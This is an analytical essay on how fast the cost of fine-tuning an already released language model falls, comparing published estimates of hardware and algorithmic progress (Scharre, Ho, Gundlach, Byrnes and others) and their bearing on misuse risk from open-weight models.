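By late 2023, researchers were asking how these methods affected the decision to release a model. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes research that makes fine-tuning cheaper, such as LoRA and QLoRA, from research that lets more people share the cost. Sharing may raise the total cost, but each participant pays less. One way to share is to train over the internet on many people's machines. In one experiment the paper cites, training was only 1.7 to 3.5 times slower over a network 100 times slower than a data centre's. Another is to combine separately trained models, for example one trained on a language with one trained on a task.

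One argument that cheaper fine-tuning raises the danger starts from people who already want to do harm. Cheaper training lowers what they must spend without changing what they hope to gain, so harm becomes worthwhile for some who would otherwise have given up. Governments can use cheap fine-tuning too, but their main problems are that they lack evidence of who carried out an attack and the legal power to act across borders, and better models solve neither. Separately, cost sharing multiplies the number of capable models that ought to be tested, and thorough tests are expensive.

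The argument holds only where computing power is the obstacle. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some people instead lack expertise or training data, and that defensive uses might reduce the total damage even if attacks become more frequent. They also credit methods like LoRA with reducing the total FLOP, but the reduction is only about a third. They list benefits of easier fine-tuning too, including independent safety research and versions of models for minority languages.

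One objection to the view that cheaper fine-tuning is dangerous is that it also helps rich companies, so poorer actors don't catch up. A reply is that large developers run short of people and attention before they run short of money. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the time and Anthropic about 160, too few to pursue more than a handful of projects at once. Both have since grown many times over, which weakens the reply. But the objection concerns relative position, while the danger in question depends on whether a small group can afford a given capability at all, however far ahead the large companies are.

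The other objection is that training a model from scratch will become so cheap that nobody will need to fine-tune an old one. In computer vision, the computing needed for a fixed result had been halving every nine months. Chan and colleagues apply this rate to GPT-4, which reportedly cost $100 million to train. The cost would fall to $1,000 after 16.6 halvings, or about 12 years, which they consider long enough to build up defences.

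That estimate leaves out the falling price of chips. Including a 49% yearly gain in price-performance cuts the wait from 12 years to just under 9. The wait also depends on the budget, so an organisation with $100,000 to spend would wait about seven and a half years at their rate. The reply still holds, because many of the same advances also make fine-tuning cheaper, and fine-tuning starts from a far lower price. Downloading a better new model for free is a more serious alternative to fine-tuning an old one, but their calculation doesn't cover it.

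In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) describe the cost of computing as a real but weakening barrier to misuse. (Chan and Bucknall are among the co-authors, so the two papers are not independent.) They accept that few people have both the skill and the computing power to modify a highly capable model, but say this may not last. More people are learning the skills, with help from online tutorials. They estimate that training Llama 2 70B cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million, while renting enough chips to run it costs about $4 an hour. Better algorithms and cheaper chips further reduce the cost of fine-tuning, so Seger and colleagues advise against relying on computing costs as a lasting limit.

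Fine-tuning also takes skill and data. Seger and colleagues estimate that the knowledge from a graduate course in machine learning is enough, though practical experience helps when a run becomes unstable or exceeds the available memory. Adding a new ability requires a suitable dataset, which is harder to find for some uses than for others.

Hosted services have since reduced the skill that fine-tuning requires. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* describes Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's first product, which lets customers choose the training method while the service manages the chips. LoRA suits such services because one copy of a large model in memory can serve many customers, each with a small adapter. This lets customers share costs in a way that Chan and colleagues did not discuss for downloadable models. Hosted training also carries less risk than training at home, since a host can inspect what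 its customers train.

### Whether the savings can recur

In the table, memory falls by a factor of almost 29, of which LoRA contributes a factor of about 8. LoRA eliminated 980 gigabytes of corrections, copies and averages and added back about 3, so a later method could save at most about 3 more gigabytes on those items.

QLoRA's share of the memory reduction, a factor of between 3 and 4, leaves a little more room for further cuts. A 70-billion-parameter model would take up about 18 gigabytes at 2 bits per weight and about 9 at 1 bit. Dettmers and colleagues tested nothing below 4 bits, though they thought 3 might work. *QA-LoRA* (2023) tried 3 and 2 bits a few months later and beat rival methods by its widest margins at those settings, but coarser rounding leaves more errors for the adapter to correct.

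Moving weights into ordinary memory has no such lower limit, but *ZeRO* cites cases in which the transfers took up to half of the training time.

Everyday practice seems to have changed little since 2023. Spheron's guide, with prices from November 2026, still recommends QLoRA for small budgets, and the 52 gigabytes of memory it lists for a 70-billion-parameter model is no lower than the earlier figures. A vendor's guide may well lag behind research, so this is weak evidence that better methods don't exist. Models have also grown, and Thinking Machines Lab says the leading ones have over a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which requires seven H100s. All of them have to be available even if the model uses only a small part of them for each token.

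A new method counts as a fall in a model's fine-tuning cost after release only if it appears after the model does. Meta released its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA in February 2023, when full fine-tuning took more than 780 gigabytes of memory, or ten 80-gigabyte chips. QLoRA appeared three months later and made it possible to fine-tune the model on a single 48-gigabyte card. For a model released in 2026, LoRA and QLoRA are both available on the first day, so they lower K, the computing cost at release, but don't change k, its yearly multiplier. Extending the 2021 to 2023 trend to such a model would count the same saving twice, once in K and again in k.

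## 2023 to 2024: the first projections of falling training costs

Chan and colleagues used one rate of software progress, taken from image recognition, to estimate when training GPT-4 would cost $1,000. Other projections from 2023 and 2024 combined progress in software and chips to estimate who could afford to train a model with a given ability, and in which year. Most of them estimate the cost of training a model from scratch, so their rates need adjusting before they apply to an already released model.

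### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. Chips convert money into operations, and algorithms convert operations into performance:

performance = algorithms(chips(money))

If better algorithms simply make each operation count for more, the two yearly gains multiply, like the two parts of the computing multiplier k.

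Two price histories they cite show how fast the combined cost can fall. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of 3.2 a year. Mosaic sold training services, so the claim also served to advertise them.

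As costs fall each year, a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, which helps the richest developers too (the performance effect).

Suppose an ability costs $10 million to train today and the cost falls fourfold each year. A laboratory with $10 million can train it immediately. Through the access effect, a company with $100,000 can train it after 3.3 years, when the cost has fallen a hundredfold, and a hobbyist with $1,000 can train it after 6.6 years. But by the time the company can train it, the laboratory's $10 million buys training that would have cost $1 billion at the start, so the company has caught up with the laboratory's old model and is still a factor of 100 behind its new one.

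The example relies on three simplifications that Pilz and colleagues also make: budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and nobody uses a model they didn't train. None is quite true. If the laboratory doubled its budget every two years, its lead would grow from 100 to over 300 by the time the company reached the original ability. Large developers also keep some methods secret. The third matters most here, because a developer who publishes weights gives everyone the ability on the same day, whatever their budget. Pilz and colleagues kept the same simplifications in the shorter version they published at a conference in 2025, and discuss releases as an exception.

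### Scharre's thousandfold projection

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, quantified the access effect, projecting that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability would fall by a factor of roughly 1,000 within five years. He used two rates from earlier studies: the computing speed that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, and the computing needed for a given language-model performance halves every 8.4 months.

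| | Factor per year | Factor over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2^(1/2.1) = 1.39 | 5.2 |
| Algorithms | 2^(12/8.4) = 2.69 | 141 |
| Both | 3.75 | about 740 |

The exact product is 740, which Scharre rounds to 1,000. A thousandfold fall over five years requires costs to fall by a factor of 3.98 each year, so "roughly four times a year" is a fair summary. Algorithms contribute far more than chips. Over five years, better algorithms alone would cut costs by a factor of 141, and better chips alone by about 5.

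His dollar examples follow from the same two rates. He puts the cost of training GPT-4 in 2022 at $50 million and projects that training an equally capable model would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. Matching a model that cost $1.5 billion to train in 2026 would cost $30 million in 2029 and $2 million in 2031.

The uncertainty is very large, mostly because of the software rate. The 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 13 months per halving for software and 1.6 to 2.9 years per doubling for chips. The five-year factor would be about 80 if both rates were at their slow ends and about 22,000 if both were at their fast ends. Both rates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction, but even a moderate error compounds over five years.

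Scharre assumed that both trends would continue uninterrupted, that buyers could get the newest chips and that better algorithms would become public. He doubted all three to some degree. Chips may approach physical limits between 2027 and 2035, export controls deny some countries the best ones, and leading developers had already begun to withhold technical details, though he thought that leaks and open research on smaller models would partly make up for this. The $50 million covers only GPT-4's final training run. He estimated that earlier runs and experiments bring the total for the largest models closer to $100 million.

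An ability can spread well before most people can afford to train a model that has it, because the cost only has to fall far enough for one developer who is willing to publish the model. Scharre counts 14 months from GPT-3 to an open equivalent and seven months from GPT-3.5 to its open equivalent. If training costs fall by a factor of 3.75 a year, they fall by only about half in seven months.

### What an improvement to an existing model is worth

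A few months before Scharre, Davidson and colleagues studied the models that people already had. They calculated the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as C′ ÷ C, where C is the compute used to train the original model and C′ is the compute needed to train an unimproved model of the same family to match the improved model's score.

They took their data from other people's experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer's developers, for example, fine-tuned a model of about 6 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Training the original model took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and the fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹, or less than 0.1% as much. Toolformer then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20 times as much as training Toolformer's original model, so the gain was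 at least 20. On the H100s of the worked example, 10¹⁹ FLOP takes about seven GPU-hours and costs about $19 at October 2026 rents.

The table lists five of the improvements from Davidson and colleagues that involve further training.

| Improvement | Training cost, as a share of the original | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | about 0.1% | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | unchanged |
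| Studying carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 10% | over 67 on hard mathematics tests; about 5 on easier ones | unchanged |
| Imitating a larger model's explanations | about 2.5% | about 10 | unchanged |
| Practising on coding puzzles that the model wrote itself | about 0.04% | over 22 | unchanged |
| Training a second copy to pick the best of 100 solutions | about 0.05% | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 200 times higher |

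A gain can be high simply because extra training barely helps on that test, which makes almost any improvement look enormous. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple curve to results on one mathematics test, the cleaned papers had an estimated gain of 1,700, or 1.2 million when the model also took a majority vote over many answers. They considered some of these estimates implausible. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their method does best, and the gains from several methods probably don't multiply when the methods are combined for the same task.

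The costs are also incomplete because they cover only computing. In one project, people labelled 800,000 steps of mathematical solutions to train a better checker. The computing came to about 0.001% of that used in the original training, but at five seconds per label, the labelling would take over 1,100 hours. Nearly all of that improvement's cost therefore falls under data in the cost equation.

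Later evidence supports the general size of the gains. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. Matching their results by ordinary training would have taken several times more compute for a set of hard science questions and orders of magnitude more for a mathematics test. Epoch AI guesses that training on another model's output reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks. *Thomson* (2026) compares further training with using more compute on every answer. A further-trained version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B averaged 71.9 points on a group of tests, while the original needed a method that used about four times as much compute per query to reach 71.2.

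If the same money buys 3.75 times as much effective training each year (Scharre's rate), a compute-equivalent gain of 5 is worth about 1.2 years of waiting and a gain of 20 about 2.3 years. An old model with a twentyfold improvement should therefore match, on the task in question, a new model trained 2.3 years later for the original price. But the compute-equivalent gain measures what an improvement achieves at one date and doesn't measure how fast the price of that improvement falls. Davidson and colleagues suggested tracking the best available gains from year to year, which would come closer to the multiplier k in the cost equation. They expected some kinds of improvement, such as choosing among many answers, to be nearly exhausted, and others, such as generating training data, to keep getting better.

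### Whether small budgets catch up

In the example with the laboratory and the company, the laboratory always stays ahead by a factor of 100. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that such a lead eventually stops mattering, because extra compute brings smaller and smaller improvements. They call models trained on a small, fixed budget "meek".

They measure a model by its loss, which is lower the better it predicts the next token of human text. With C as the effective compute, they use

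loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of training removes. The paper then compares a developer who always spends $1,000 with one who starts at $1,000 and whose spending grows by a factor of 3.57 each year. Both benefit from chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8. With these numbers, the formula gives the following results.

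| Years | Larger budget | Loss above the floor, $1,000 budget | Loss above the floor, larger budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, although by year ten one developer is spending 340,000 times as much as the other. Using an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, delays the peak to nine or ten years.

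Pilz and colleagues had allowed for this apparent contradiction of the performance effect. They noted that where performance has a ceiling, the leaders reach it and others catch up, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits. The disagreement is therefore about how often a ceiling exists. They also noted that a tiny lead can still be decisive in direct competition, such as automated trading.

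*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at MIT, shows that whether scores converge depends on the measure. Any score with an upper limit, such as a percentage of correct answers, eventually converges. A score without a limit converges only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. The length of task that a model can complete grows much faster than that.

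Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. If it makes an error on a fraction e of steps, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 0.69 ÷ e steps. Now take a cheap model with an error rate of 1% and an expensive one with 0.1%, and let both improve tenfold:

| | Cheap model | Expensive model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps done correctly, before | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
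| Steps done correctly, after | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.09 points |
| Task length, before | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
| Task length, after | 693 steps | 6,931 steps | 6,238 steps |

The same two models are now closer in accuracy, but the gap in the length of tasks they can complete has grown. Someone who checks a model's work every few steps will soon hardly notice the difference between them, while someone who wants to delegate a month of work will notice it more each year.

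The evidence so far doesn't settle the question. Gundlach and colleagues found that on a knowledge test, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use were quickly catching up with the best models overall. When they sorted models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a roughly constant time. It also doubts that developers with a tenth of the compute can fully make up the difference through efficiency, even with help from distillation.

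Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning and training on model-written data. Their formula describes how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text, but with these methods a model can learn skills that the text doesn't contain. Much of today's fine-tuning uses these methods, so the formula is weak evidence about fine-tuned models.

This dispute matters less, though, for the cost of one fixed improvement, such as raising a particular model from 60% to 75% on a particular test. The access effect alone determines when someone can afford that improvement. The performance effect determines how much it is still worth by then, compared with what richer developers have. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar distinction for misuse. Most of the danger from some harms arises once a model can reliably do a certain thing, however much better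 other models are, while the danger from others, such as attacks on defenders who also use AI, depends on relative strength.

### Why the rates don't carry over to a released model

Scharre's figure of 3.75 and the formula of Pilz and colleagues both describe the cost of training a new model to match an older one's performance. Whoever trains the new model can use every improvement made since the older one came out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives rotary embeddings, which encode the order of tokens, and filtering of the training text as examples of better software. Someone who fine-tunes a released model inherits the developer's choices on both. They can filter their own examples, but not the trillions of tokens the model has already learned from.

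Cheaper chips help with either job, so the open question is how much of the software progress reaches a fixed model. Take an improvement that needs $100,000 of computing at release, and assume that rents follow chip prices:

| Gains that apply | Yearly multiplier k | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 0.72 | $37,000 | $19,000 |
| Chips and all of Scharre's software rate | 0.27 | $1,900 | $140 |

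After five years, the two assumptions give costs that differ by a factor of 141, which is Scharre's entire software gain. The estimates are $19,000, which a small company could pay, and $140, which almost anyone could pay. The true cost could also fall outside this range, because chip rental prices can rise even as chips improve, and a new training method could cut the cost of a particular improvement faster than the cost of training from scratch.

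The difference in rates also limits how long fine-tuning an old model stays cheaper than training a new one. If better chips lower the cost of both, but better software lowers only the cost of training from scratch, then training from scratch becomes cheaper relative to fine-tuning by a factor of 2.69 each year. Fine-tuning that initially costs a ten-thousandth as much as a new model of equal ability would stay cheaper for about nine years. If it initially costs a tenth as much, close to the share that the extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 took, it would stay cheaper for 2.3 years. After that, it would be better to train a new model or wait for someone else to publish one.

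## 2024 to 2026: how fast software reduces the computing needed

Scharre's thousandfold projection rests mostly on one number, a halving of the necessary computing every 8.4 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, derived it from 231 models that appeared between 2012 and 2023. For each model they had the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the loss on standard collections of text. They fitted a formula in which parameters and tokens become more effective every year:

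loss = A ÷ (N × e^(n × t))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(d × t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, n and d are the yearly rates of improvement, and the other letters describe how much size and data help at any one time. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the computing needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of e^(n + d) each year. The best fit was a factor of 2.7, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.4. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study, which is almost certainly the same interval rounded.)

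Ho and colleagues cautioned that their formula can't separate better algorithms from better data, and that their rate implies a 22,000-fold saving over nine years, which nothing in their dataset shows directly. They also deliberately left out improvements to fine-tuning, so the most widely quoted rate of software progress doesn't include them.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a more basic problem with the formula, which treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. In fact their skill varies, and they choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If more skilled developers use more data, the fitted effect of data will include some of the effect of their skill, and the estimate of progress will be too low. If they use less data because they can get competitive results with less, the estimate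 will be too high.

Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give an exponent β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so if the experiments are right, the fit overstates the rate about ninefold. The computing needed would then fall by a factor of only 1.12 a year and take more than six years to halve. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho has since called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a newsletter for Epoch AI.

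### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides which model gets which method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Their modern Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type it replaced. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have given 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for changes they didn't test, the total gain stayed below 100 times, far below 22,000.

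Most of the missing progress appeared in experiments that varied the size of the training run. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of text, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes a further factor of 3.7. Smaller innovations bring the total to 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year. An earlier version of the calculation gave 2.23 times a year at 10²³ FLOP. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the whole period was only about 20 times, or 1.3 times a year, which is slower than the improvement in chips.

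According to Epoch AI, the calculation extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP. But whatever the exact numbers, the finding implies that the measured growth in efficiency depends on which model is used for comparison. For a series of ever larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts, meaning that only part of the model works on each token, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The same series stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at every scale, so by that measure the growth is zero. An open-weight model released in 2026 is already a Transformer, so its owner can't gain again from the switch from LSTMs.

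For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the computing needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe on the newest data improved on the oldest pair by 1.57 times a year. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued that most of the progress came from data, but without such an experiment. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help big models less, because they have spare capacity for mediocre text. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same archive of web pages, which limits the gains from further selection.

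### Why other estimates are much higher

Later statistical studies of recent models find much faster rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. The study places 179 models on one scale of ability, uses families of Llama models to estimate how much ability extra computing buys, and attributes the rest of the improvement to software. The estimate depends heavily on which family is used. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The calculation also assumes that software gains are the same at every scale of computing, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

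Aaron Scher used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. For each level of a combined benchmark score, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them. The compute needed fell about 60-fold a year on average, with the levels weighted by his own judgement. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

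Trend lines fitted to so few points can be badly wrong. One score level in Scher's data implied that the computing needed falls 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure, and even within one dataset the rate differs between tests. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025. Progress shared by all developers cut the computing needed for a fixed score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, by a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods compared are about 1.6 years apart, so this is a factor of roughly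 3.5 a year. On hard mathematics problems, shared progress cut the computing needed by a factor of 11, or about 4.4 a year.

Among major developers, the smallest training run that reached a low fixed score shrank 50-fold over roughly two years, or by a factor of about 7 a year. With small developers included, it shrank nearly 8,000-fold, or by a factor of about 90 a year. The smallest run shrinks so much faster than the average because some developers are up to 61 times as efficient as others, and the efficiency of models from a single company can differ by a factor of more than 40. Scher's method follows these record-low runs, which suits the question of when someone will first be able to train a model of a given ability, but the record-holder is nearly always a different model from the previous one.

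| Source | What it compares | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1 | none given |
| Patel and Han | Experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Average progress on a knowledge test | about 3.5 | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
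| MIRI (Scher) | Record-setting models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200 for the forecast of 20 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho), 2026 | Personal judgement from all the evidence | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Anson Ho's guess of 10 times a year is meant to cover everything, including post-training, the fine-tuning that a developer does before release. But he says no published estimate fully captures post-training, because developers reveal too little about how much computing it takes. He also doubts that algorithms alone could explain his figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so his rate would imply a gain of about a million-fold between two models with fairly similar designs.

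Some of the fast estimates also leave out the cost of the large "teacher" model that a small model learns from, because analysts usually count only the small model's training. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, for 3% of the training compute, which looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency if the teacher's cost is ignored. The cost equation has a separate term for the teacher, D, so applying this gain to the computing term would count it twice.

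### Which gains reach a released model

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes divides software progress into five categories: the core learning algorithm, methods for handling longer texts, optimizations for a particular set-up, data, and new abilities that can't be measured as efficiency gains, such as learning to use tools. He has no experience of training language models and says he wrote the piece quickly, but his division is useful because the categories differ in how they help someone who starts with an already trained model.

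He checks it against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost about $73 seven years later, a 600-fold fall. The factors in the second column are his guesses.

| Source of the saving | Factor over 7 years | Factor per year | Can a released model benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 | Yes, through the price of a FLOP |
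| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 1.26 | Mostly not |
| Optimizations | 2.5 | 1.14 | Yes, up to a limit |
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 | Only through new training examples |

Excluding hardware improvements, software reduced the computing needed by a factor of 100, or a factor of 1.9 per year. The optimizations and the data together reduced it by a factor of 20, or a factor of 1.5 per year.

Improvements in architecture are the clearest example of gains that don't carry over to a released model, because its weights work only in the architecture they were trained for. Gains from a better balance between model size and training text don't carry over either, because the developer settled that balance before release. Even innovations that help small training runs don't necessarily help fine-tuning. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) lists three innovations that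 save computing at any scale: rotary embeddings, layer normalization and FlashAttention. Such innovations together gave up to a 3.5-fold gain in the paper's small test models. Rotary embeddings and layer normalization are part of a model's design, so they are fixed at release. A user can add only FlashAttention later, because it is a faster way to carry out the same attention calculation.

Faster code also makes an old model cheaper to fine-tune, but the possible saving is limited. The worked example assumed that a chip runs at 40% of its rated peak, so perfect code would cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, or about 1.2 times a year over five years. Byrnes puts the possible gain at perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version and threefold after the obvious fixes. He also points out that this work never ends, because chips and models keep changing. Engineers tune their code for the models that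 people currently use, so their later work helps the owner of an old model less.

The gain from lower precision is also limited, to about fourfold for a move from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic. Byrnes warns against counting such gains under both hardware and software. Epoch AI's trend of 49% a year for chips mostly excludes them, so a forecast based on it can add the saving from lower precision once, under software. A forecast based on peak speed in each chip's fastest format already includes that saving, so it can't add it again.

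Improvements in data carry over in part to models that have already been released, because fine-tuning examples can get better every year, and a small set of good examples may replace a large set of poor ones. Only some methods for handling longer texts carry over. Some require a different kind of attention from the start, while one called YaRN lets an already trained model handle longer texts with only a little further training.

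Better training methods carry over most directly, since a new way of scoring attempts or adjusting weights can work on any model, but the starting model still matters. Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work on language models partly because the models had become good enough to succeed occasionally on their own. A model that never solves a problem gets no signal to learn from, whatever the method. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports an experiment in which a much larger model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. The owner of the smaller model would have to switch models to get that saving.

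The falling cost of running models should be discounted in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a given score on a hard science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year among open-weight models (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). Byrnes attributes most of that decline to small new models that learned from large ones. Reinforcement learning on an old model requires generating text with that model, so it benefits little from the decline.

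### Measurements on fixed models

Measuring the rate directly would require recording the least computing needed each year to bring the same released model to the same target score. No published study does this, though a few come close, mostly in reinforcement learning.

*DAPO* (2025) comes closest to measuring how fast software reduces the computing needed to fine-tune a given model. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to solve 47% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. About two months later, the DAPO project started from the same model and reached 50% in half as many training steps. A plain version of the standard method, GRPO, reached only 30%. This doesn't show that the computing needed halves every two months, which would be a factor of 64 a year. The amount of computing per step varies, and DAPO discards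 problems on which every attempt gets the same score, so it has to generate more attempts to replace them. The improvement also came from correcting early weaknesses in a new technique, so there was no reason to expect a second halving two months later.

Progress on another old model looks slower. *FIPO* (2026), published a year after DAPO, compares three methods on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. GRPO reached 22% on the same competition, DAPO 36% and the new method 40%. The gain over DAPO is about one problem in thirty. The differences were smaller on the following year's competition, and *FIPO* suggests that the small model itself had become the bottleneck. These are final scores, so they don't show how much less computing the new method would need to reach 36%.

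Final scores and savings are connected, though, and the connection explains why a single yearly rate fits badly. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training runs and found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the computing spent, M is the amount that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Many details of a recipe changed only how fast the score rose. Others changed the ceiling. Solving for the computing needed to reach a target gives

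C = M × ((target − start) ÷ (ceiling − target))^(1/B)

If B is taken as 1 for simplicity, a run that improves a model from 60% to 75% needs 7.5 × M when the ceiling is 77%. A new method that raises the ceiling to 80% and changes nothing else cuts this to 3 × M, which is 60% less computing. With a ceiling of 90% the run needs only M, and with one below 75% no amount of computing is enough. A higher ceiling can therefore make an ambitious improvement much cheaper within a year, or possible for the first time, while hardly changing the cost of an easy one on the same model.

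Other evidence is less direct. Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study of programs that learned to play video games and control simulated bodies. The number of trials needed for a given performance halved every 5 to 18 months, which means it fell by a factor of 1.6 to 5.3 a year. But those programs learned from scratch, and trials are only one part of the computing. Anthropic has published a figure of 3 times a year for post-training, which it calls an informal estimate and doesn't explain. Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, considers it likely that reinforcement learning has become substantially more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, but notes that the data is thin.

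### A lower rate with a wide range

A reasonable central estimate is that better software reduces the computing needed by a factor of about 1.7 a year, within a range of 1.1 to 4. The central figure lies between the results of two rough calculations. Byrnes's factors for optimizations and data combine to 1.5 a year. Patel and Han measured a gain of 1.51 times a year from data alone, which comes to 1.8 when multiplied by 1.2 for faster code. Both calculations take their data term from initial training, where the supply of text is quite different, so the agreement between them isn't strong evidence. The factor would be 1.1 if the training recipe was already good at release and only the code improved, and 4 if new training methods kept arriving and kept working on the old model, about as fast as the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found in mathematics.

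The table applies these rates to an improvement that needs $100,000 of computing at release, with rental prices held constant.

| Fall in computing needed, per year | Cost after 3 years | Cost after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | $75,000 | $62,000 |
| 1.7 times | $20,000 | $7,000 |
| 4 times | $1,600 | $100 |
| 10 times (Anson Ho's guess for new models) | $100 | $1 |

The last row is hard to believe for a fixed model. At October 2026 rental prices, a dollar buys about 22 minutes on one H100, which is hardly enough to test a 32-billion-parameter model properly, let alone train it.

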